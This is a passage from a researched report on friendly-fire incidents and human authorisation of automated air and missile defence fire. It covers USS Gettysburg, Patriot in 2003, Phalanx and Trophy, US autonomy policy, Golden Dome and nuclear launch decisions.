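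On the night of 21 December, Truman's jets struck targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group shot down several drones and at least one anti-ship cruise missile. As the jets came back to land, watchstanders on Gettysburg thought the carrier had already recovered all its aircraft. They mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired one missile at each. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers picked them up. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. Air Force Times reported that the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

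The navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many names and conclusions removed. It describes failures in most of the equipment meant to show Gettysburg's crew which aircraft were friendly. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed repeatedly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

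Just as damaging, nobody had told the people on duty that the IFF was faulty, according to The Washington Times (2025). Their shift had taken over in the combat information center as the jets were returning, and they saw the Super Hornets as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly. On a ship with working IFF, the lack of a friendly reply would have been a reason for suspicion. On Gettysburg it meant very little, but the operators could not know that without being told.

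The Gettysburg investigation found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that others at several levels could have prevented it. This is a harsher verdict than Fogarty gave Rogers. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes findings that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident but did not use what the navy calls forceful backup, which means speaking up and intervening when a colleague seems to be making a mistake.

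One reason was that the ships had hardly worked together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It had no part in planning that night's strikes, and its captain was surprised to learn that some of the returning jets had received new orders to help defend the ships. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the navy's official summary, cites both the lack of joint training and cohesion and the lack of backup on the cruiser. Time pressure made these weaknesses more dangerous, since a crew with an hour to spare could have telephoned the carrier, though a well-practised crew would probably have needed much less time.

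The strike group's commanders also had a veto but failed to use it. At 11:25 p.m. UTC, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where the crew had marked an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who oversaw operations for the group's staff, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have prevented the shot at the second jet.

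Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so an order after two minutes would have come too late for the second crew. Most of the five-minute delay therefore mattered only for aircraft that the cruiser had not yet fired on, such as the third jet.

The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and officials said in December 2025 that the navy was still fixing such faults across the fleet. The navy also started 15 training initiatives. It was thus working to improve the system's information and the crews' ability to question it, while leaving the decision to fire with people.

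A human decision made close to the target can fail in the same way. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. If that account is correct, the pilot approved the shots himself while flying near the jets, and still fired on friendly aircraft.

### Would more automation have helped?

On both cruisers, a person still had to approve a launch, rather than veto an automatic one. On Vincennes, time pressure made that approval much less meaningful. Rogers weighed the case and held fire once before consenting, but he was relying on his crew's mistaken reports of a diving fighter. On Gettysburg, investigators found that there was enough time, so haste is only part of the explanation. Bad data and a poorly integrated crew had made approval a weaker safeguard before the captain had to decide.

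The Aegis computers had the correct altitude and IFF code all along, so the 1988 case seems to support the view that people were the weak part and the machine should have done more. Automating the reports would almost certainly have helped. Fogarty recommended that the navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the range gate follow whichever track an operator selected. Crowe suggested a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. With these changes, the correct information could have reached Rogers without passing through a frightened petty officer and an adviser who did not check.

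Automating the decision to fire is different, because a rule can be wrong even when the data are correct. Crowe's main reasons for defending the shot would have held even if nobody had misread a screen. A machine that fired at any contact coming from a military airfield, heading for the ship during a battle and ignoring warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 even with perfect data. Under the sample rule given by Prengaman and colleagues, which requires both a failed IFF query and a speed of at least 500 knots, the ship would not have fired, since the airliner never exceeded 400 knots. Whether the passengers lived would then have depended on which conditions an officer had chosen before the battle.

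The case for more automation is even weaker in 2024, because Gettysburg's identification data were faulty. An automatic rule that treated the lack of a friendly IFF reply as a sign of danger would have counted the ship's own malfunction as evidence against the jets. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the crew partly for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Trusting only his computers might have led Rogers to hold fire, but it would not have helped the captain of Gettysburg, whose computers showed the returning jets as unknown.

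Automation that monitored the equipment would have been more useful to Gettysburg. If the system had detected that IFF was unreliable and put a warning beside every unknown contact, the new shift would have learned about the problem, which the previous shift had failed to pass on. The system could also have required a call to the carrier before anyone fired at a contact that might be a returning jet. That call would take time, and the crew might not have had enough against a real cruise missile. But the investigators thought the crew had enough time that night, and the people on the carrier knew that their jets were still in the air.

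## Patriot in 2003: from asking permission to allowing a veto

The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg had to consent before their ships fired. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can work the same way, but it also has a mode in which it fires unless someone stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Commanders then withdrew the batteries' freedom to fire, which protected friendly aircraft but made it hard for Patriot to stop a fast missile.

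### One switch, two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. Only the cabin is staffed during a battle, by an officer and an enlisted operator at two consoles. Under the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), they choose between a semi-automatic and an automatic mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

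Both modes begin the same way. The radar finds an object, and the computer tracks it, queries it by IFF and compares its flight with stored profiles. The computer then labels the object, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signals), and ranks the targets by priority.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator selects a target and orders the shot, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target and launches the missile while operators watch and can overrule it, so a human is on the loop. In either mode, operators can abort a missile already in flight.

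*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence how the computer handles a target. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, and much of the public history of the two modes comes from him.

### How the Army came to accept automatic fire

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules behind the automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's crew gave permission to begin, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would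 accept a high risk of error. Patriot defends the lower sky, where friendly aircraft are common and a radar track can be ambiguous.

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in January 1984. The studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its "brittle" rules could not reliably handle unusual or unclear cases. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was already available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

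The Army changed its approach because of ballistic missiles. Upgrades beginning in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks such an engagement has too many steps, and too little time, for a person to take part directly.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives rough timings of 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to confirm the target, and another 20 seconds to prepare a launcher. Iraq's Al Hussein missile flew for six or seven minutes and its Al Samoud for three or four. These figures seem to leave time for a person to approve a shot at one missile, although the radar may detect it only partway through its flight and the interceptor needs time to reach it. If five Al Samouds arrived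 together and each took a minute to confirm, the crew would need five minutes, and all five would have landed by then. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against a mass attack, and Hawley accepts automatic fire in that situation.

Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In a 1992 paper, he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. The Army then had less experienced crews operate Patriot and trained them for less time. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley sums up the resulting culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

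Hawley had lost this argument in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness. However, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, came to a similar view after its own inquiry. It found that Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to choices that software developers made years or decades earlier.

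### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew launched, and the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator.

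The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry, states that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The Board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that Patriot's rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

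Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was "operating in autonomous mode" because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The RAF inquiry also used "autonomously" to mean that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself, as some accounts suggest. Its crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, and they could not see the wider air picture.

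The British summary does not name the battery's mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests that the launch needed their consent. The evidence for automatic mode is weaker. A slide by Bertuccelli says that the 2003 shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in that mode, but gives no source. Hawley blames both accidents on the Army's reliance on automatic operation and writes that batteries could "remain" in automatic mode after the Tornado was lost, but he never states which mode this crew had selected. Soldiers most probably decided to fire, although the published evidence does not prove it.

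Sources also disagree about how long they had. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The British figure of about a minute is more credible because the RAF inquiry had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army's investigators. A minute is well over the 15 seconds a manual decision typically takes.

Although the crew had time to think, their approval was close to nominal because they had little information. The computer supplied both the symbol and the report of an unanswered IFF query, and without a link to the wider air picture, the crew had no independent way to check either.

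Waiting might have saved the Tornado. The inquiry judged that the computer would probably have changed the aircraft's label as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to fire early and had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. US Central Command's investigation found that they had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news release.

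On Vincennes, more trust in the computers might have helped. The Patriot crew trusted their machine, and it was wrong.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before a battery fired. Patriot's automatic mode had no setting for this, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track a target and select it for engagement, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. The crew therefore had to approve a launch again, rather than only being able to veto it.

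A commander might bring launchers to ready simply to be prepared. But if the computer had already chosen a target, that order removed the only thing preventing a launch, even though nobody had designed it as an order to fire.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, which drew on US Central Command's summary of its investigation. There was no missile. Hawley writes that the battalion's tactical director, who oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the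 ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* adds that White saw the interceptor coming and tried to dodge it.

Hawley attributes the false track to interference between radars. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, explains how this could happen when two similar radars track the same aircraft. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it picks up an echo of the other radar's pulse, it measures from the wrong starting time. An error of 100 microseconds shifts the target's apparent position by 15 kilometres, so the computer may register an object where there is none. MIT Technology Review reports that Postol also suggested the system then matched such false targets to real aircraft nearby. If he is right, the agreement between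 the two batteries was weak evidence that the track was real, because the same interference could have misled both.

In another account, the approval was more deliberate. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, according to which Patriot recommended firing and an operator agreed "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Central Command's summary falls between the two accounts. According to the summary, the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status", which suggests that its staff did mean to fire.

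How to prevent a repeat depends on which account is right. If the director knowingly accepted a bad recommendation, he needed better information or more practice at questioning the system. If Hawley is right, the director did not realise that he was approving anything, and even a well-informed officer could have made the same mistake. Hawley, who studied the accident for the Army, describes the standby arrangement in more detail, but the public record does not settle what the director intended.

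An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was an unfair judgement made with hindsight. The director still had a veto during the missile's few seconds of flight, but to use it he would have had to recognise that his order had launched a missile and that the target was false.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

During the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The two wrongful shots amount to about one for every 20,500 sorties, but two for every nine missiles engaged.

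| Compared with | Wrong shots | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition sorties | 2 | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Patriot engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Both of the first two rates are correct. A pilot wants to know how likely a flight is to end in a Patriot attack, which was about 1 in 20,500. Someone about to approve a shot wants to know how often such shots are mistakes, and in this war the answer was nearly one in five. The link between the two is

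share of shots that are wrong = Fe / (Fe + M)

where F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance of firing at any one of them, and M is the number of real missiles engaged. Here Fe is 2 and M is 9, which gives 2/11. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles that Patriot engaged, the same error rate would have made only about 0.2% of shots wrong. Patriot's designers had prepared for something closer to that war.

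With only nine real incoming missiles, keeping wrong shots to 1% of the total would have required Patriot to fire at no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000, a rate 22 times lower than its actual one. Even the actual rate required considerable accuracy, because each flight could pass within view of several batteries. The Board estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

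The percentages are rough, since one fewer mistake would have cut 18% to 10%. Ignoring every alarm could have been worse, because nine of the eleven engagements were against real missiles, and a ballistic missile that gets through can kill far more people than an aircraft carries. The crews needed a quick way to tell real missiles from friendly aircraft, such as a working link to someone who knew where the aircraft were.

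An operator can learn more from the separate rows for the two kinds of missile than from the overall 18%. The ballistic missile label was usually right. The only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile hit a Tornado, which supports the RAF inquiry's complaint that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad for Iraq. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it is a reason to require more evidence for the anti-radiation label.

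The Board judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles, counting eight of its nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of those missiles caused damage or deaths. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units did not fire at six other missiles because of where they were likely to land. A stricter approval step had to prevent fratricide without losing this protection.

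### Taking back permission to fire

Patriot units operate under Air Force control in wartime. After White's death, the Air Force barred them from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. According to Trench Art, commanders also forbade crews to put their launchers on fully automatic. Within two weeks of the first shootdown, the decision to fire had moved from a crew, or a computer the crew could overrule, to a headquarters elsewhere.

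Hawley thinks the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get an answer. The units launched no more missiles in that campaign, and "luckily", he writes, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot. The rule was therefore never tested. If Iraq had fired another salvo, some missiles might have landed while crews waited for permission.

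The Defense Science Board wanted a more permanent solution that gave operators more control over what a battery does. It also called for better identification and communication, because IFF had performed very poorly and a battery could be "very much alone". These measures depend on each other, because an operator with more authority but no better information would have been in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

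Engineers later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The launchers no longer have to be on standby, so an order to make them ready need not also be an order to fire.

Training changed less. The Army began using situations like those of 2003 to teach crews that Patriot can be wrong and how to question its labels. But fratricide was still frequent in a 2006 test of new software, and many of the same human errors reappeared. In 2017 Hawley still found that training was too short for such a complex system and that operators moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar incidents continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

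He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts whether any training could make people reliable at watching a machine for hours and stepping in at the right moment. If so, Weapon Safe has an advantage over a veto, because an inattentive crew would fail to fire rather than fail to stop a shot. That helps friendly pilots, but not the people threatened by an incoming missile. The advantage disappears if the crew consents to whatever the computer recommends.

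### Who authorises a shot now

The Army has kept both modes and uses them for different targets. According to the Army's air and missile defence manual, quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. They can engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in either mode, but such engagements are "typically conducted in the automatic mode".

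This division uses automatic fire where time is shortest, but it relies on the computer's label. In 2003 the computer labelled the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Under the newer rule, both would still have been among the targets that crews typically engage automatically. The rule protects an aircraft that the system recognises as one, but the safety of an aircraft mistaken for a missile depends on better software, working IFF, a crew that chooses to require consent, or a headquarters that withholds permission.

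How far down the chain of command permission to fire is delegated varies between campaigns. Under the U.S. Army's (2020) manual, control over firing follows the joint force commander's directives and rests with the people to whom he delegates it. In 2017, according to Hawley, the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. A commander could delegate authority in advance if he expects a mass attack, or keep it at headquarters if he expects many friendly jets in the air.

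The United States has not published the rules that its Patriot crews followed in the 2026 war with Iran. ARI's policy report *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026) still lists Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. This shows that the automatic capability remains, but it does not show how often crews used it.

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 does not fill the gap, because none of the three accounts cited here identifies Patriot as the weapon. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (U.S. CENTCOM, 2026) blames Kuwaiti air defences. *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* (Laird) describes operators misreading a cluttered radar picture. In *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026), the Iranian pilots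 blame a Kuwaiti fighter jet and the confusion caused by their own raid. Nor was Patriot responsible when the US military lost an F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December 2026. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

In the fighting over Kuwait, however, Iranian aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles were attacking while American jets flew in the same area. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2005 that future wars would combine missile and air defence in this way. A Patriot crew that must approve every shot may be too slow to stop the missiles, but an automatic battery may fire at a jet it has misidentified.

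Better information can ease that conflict by making checks faster. In May 2026 the US State Department approved an emergency sale to Kuwait of IFF equipment and a command system that links separate air defences into one network (Binnie, 2026, *US approves IBCS for Kuwait*). Poland already uses the command system with its Patriot batteries. With a reliable shared picture, a crew might identify a friendly jet within seconds instead of calling a distant headquarters. But against a large enough salvo, even a few seconds per target would be too long, and a commander would have to decide beforehand which labels to trust.

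## Which weapons may fire without individual approval, and why nuclear launch is treated differently

Some weapons must fire so quickly that a ship's captain or a tank commander has to authorise them before a target appears. A nuclear launch must also be decided within minutes, yet the United States and China have both said that a person must keep control of the decision.

### Weapons that crews switch on beforehand

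Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, used as a ship's last defence against missiles. It is effective out to roughly 1.5 kilometres, a distance that a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, puts it in automatic mode. The gun then searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself, correcting its aim by following its bullets on radar. It fires at objects that are approaching the ship within a set range of speeds and could still hit it. It does not send an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query. An operator can order it to hold fire or return it to a mode in which it waits for a command.

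Auto-Special, the most automatic setting on Aegis, covers a much wider area than Phalanx because the ship's missiles fly much further than Phalanx's bullets. Officers write doctrine statements like those of the Ship Self-Defense System, with conditions such as speed, altitude, bearing and IFF response, and the captain decides when to activate them. Aegis then fires at whatever meets the conditions, which could include a crewed aircraft if the officers set them too loosely. The crew can break off an engagement, and a fire inhibit switch blocks every launch from the ship. Because the targets may be many kilometres away, the crew may have more time to use this veto than the one over Phalanx.

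Armoured vehicles have the shortest time to respond. A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 250 metres per second and starts 100 metres away arrives in 0.4 seconds. The people whom Woods and colleagues tested needed 0.23 seconds just to click a mouse. Israel's Trophy system, which the US Army has also bought for its Abrams tanks, uses small radars to find incoming rockets and missiles, and fires a burst of metal fragments at any that it calculates will hit the vehicle. Russia's Arena was designed to react only to objects approaching at between 70 and 700 metres per second, which excludes bullets and thrown stones. Crews switch these systems on when they expect an attack, and can switch them off when friendly infantry are close enough for the fragments to hurt them. Nobody can stop an individual shot, so a crew that sees the system misfire can only prevent the next one.

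### A gun left in standby and a gun left on

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for a ship trading with Iran. Stark's crew had known about the aircraft for well over ten minutes, but they began to warn it by radio only after it had launched its first missile from about 22 nautical miles away. The ship's radar operators never identified the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one seconds before it hit. The attack killed 37 sailors. The crew fired nothing in defence, and the ship's Phalanx was in standby.

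The Navy's investigators blamed the captain of the Stark and the officer directing its weapons, since the rules of engagement already allowed them to defend the ship. The officers lost time because they did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as a threat and so did not prepare the weapons, not because anyone was slow to approve a shot. Even when a person can authorise weapons in advance, she must recognise in time that she should.

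Switching on the Phalanx gun might not have saved the Stark. On frigates of its class, the gun sits at the stern, and the ship's structure blocked its fire toward the missiles, which came from ahead on the port side. The captain would also have had to turn the ship. An Exocet takes over two minutes to fly 22 nautical miles, so there was time to turn if someone had noticed the launch.

Captains also had a reason to leave the gun off, because in automatic mode it could hit friendly ships. On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, clouds of metallic strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, but nobody died. A British destroyer shot down one of the Silkworms, and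 the other fell into the sea.

The gun misidentified the chaff and could not detect that a friendly ship lay beyond it. A person with a few seconds to spare could have seen that from the positions of the two ships. An officer could also have foreseen the danger and forbidden automatic fire in Missouri's direction, but that would have left Jarrett open to a missile from the same side.

### The Pentagon's exemption for sudden attacks

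US policy treats this kind of defence as a special case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Most new weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three senior officials again before they are fielded.

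Weapons under an operator's supervision are exempt from that senior review if they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on a base with people in it or on a crewed ship or vehicle. The exemption covers both a single fast missile and a large salvo. Phalanx and Trophy fit it closely, and so does Patriot's automatic mode when it defends a base against ballistic missiles.

The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, objects rather than people. This protects a soldier on foot better than a pilot, since an aircraft is materiel too. The weapon must still meet the directive's other requirements. Its makers must test it realistically, its controls must show operators how to turn functions on and off, and it must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator, which brings back human approval when the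 weapon reaches the limits its commander set.

Some of these operators supervise their weapons only in a limited sense. The directive calls for a person who can intervene before a malfunction causes unacceptable damage. An Aegis operator may be able to stop the shot, but a Trophy operator can only stop a series of shots after the first has gone wrong.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2012 exemption covered defences aboard a crewed platform or at a staffed base. The 2023 revision added networked defences, whose weapons may be located away from the place they protect, and weapons that defend drones. Exempting weapons that defend drones weakens the original justification, because a slow decision then puts a drone at risk rather than a crew.

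The 2023 rules set out here may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In July, Tan described the update as still pending.

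The memorandum hints at the direction of the revision by calling for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A veto would meet this definition and an off switch might, but requiring consent to each action would go well beyond it. Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change. But in a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement.

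Congress has also tried to track exceptions. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. Such notices cover new weapons that bypassed review, but would not cover a captain's decision to switch on a weapon the Navy already has.

### Golden Dome and who turns the dial

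Golden Dome, the United States' planned missile shield over its own territory, would extend automatic defence from a single ship to a continent. It would combine existing systems such as Patriot and Aegis with new sensors and, if they prove affordable, interceptors in orbit. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, told a Senate subcommittee in April that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035. He promised that it would "expand decision space" for the country's leaders, but did not discuss who or what would decide to fire.

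In August he told a missile-defence conference in Alabama that the programme uses AI mainly to combine data from many sensors, but also needs it to match interceptors to threats. Operators could choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated", as Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports. He expects them to choose more automation as a battle speeds up. In September he added that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime.

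This promise covers the period when the system will have the fewest decisions to make. The important choice is whether to move the dial. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme and work in the defence industry, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system would refuse, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. Their model is Israel's civil-defence warnings, which can go out within seconds of a radar detection because officials wrote and rehearsed the rules beforehand. The comparison makes automated interception look less risky than it is, because a false siren sends people to shelters for no reason, whereas a false interception destroys something.

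Orbital interceptors need more automation against larger attacks. A long-range missile with solid fuel burns for about three minutes, and the interceptor has to reach it in that time. If detecting and tracking the missile takes 45 seconds and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to get there, 35 seconds remain, enough for one officer to judge two missiles at 15 seconds each. Against a hundred missiles, she could at most approve a response to the whole attack and let the computer assign interceptors to missiles.

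Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* describes a first phase aimed at deterring a strike on US leaders and a limited attack by a rogue nation. The speed of an attack by one or two missiles does not by itself rule out human approval of each interception. Barrett (2026) reports in *'It's not science fiction'* that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to start in the loop but eventually be outside it. His company sells such defences, so his forecast is better evidence of what the industry hopes to supply than of what commanders will accept.

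### The minutes before a nuclear launch

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Satellites and radars must detect the attack, officers must assess it and reach the president, he must decide, and crews must receive and carry out his order before the incoming warheads destroy their missiles. If the steps before his decision take ten minutes and the steps after it take five, he has 15 minutes to decide in a land-based attack and no time if a submarine missile lands in 15 minutes. Published estimates of a president's decision time are often about ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six.

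Even six minutes is 24 times the 15 seconds for a decision about one radar contact. But the president would face a far harder judgment, and like the captain of the Vincennes, he would depend on other people's summary of what the sensors showed.

The best-known test of those summaries came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker south of Moscow. A new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Those radars could not yet have detected missiles so far away, so the lack of a detection proved little at first. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the satellites'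 software misclassified as rocket exhaust.

Petrov had no authority to launch, although popular accounts often credit him with refusing to. His job was to judge the warning and pass it upwards, and senior officers might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported the attack as real. He kept a false report from frightened leaders who would have had to decide within minutes how to respond. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. He later said he had been about evenly split on whether the warning was real.

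His scepticism was also sound because, as with Patriot in 2003, the rarer real attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so every alarm of one has been false. In November 1979, for example, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a mass Soviet attack until officers checked the satellites and radars directly.

### Promises to keep a person in control

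In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires him to consult anyone first. Officers check that the order comes from him but do not vote on it. A launch therefore requires a human decision, but one person makes it, and the law does not guarantee him enough time or information to decide well.

The defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provides for no inspections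 or penalties, and Russia did not join it.

These commitments cover the decision to launch, but Petrov worked at an earlier stage, judging whether an attack was under way. A country could replace every officer in his position with software that reports attacks to its leader and still say truthfully that a human made the decision. The Biden administration had already covered this gap in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. In October 2024, guidance issued alongside Biden's national security memorandum on AI banned using AI to remove that human.

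NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. NSPM-11's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. The statute on carrying out nuclear decisions remains in force, but public protection for the human role in informing those decisions is weaker than it was in 2024.

### Authority given in advance, and Perimeter

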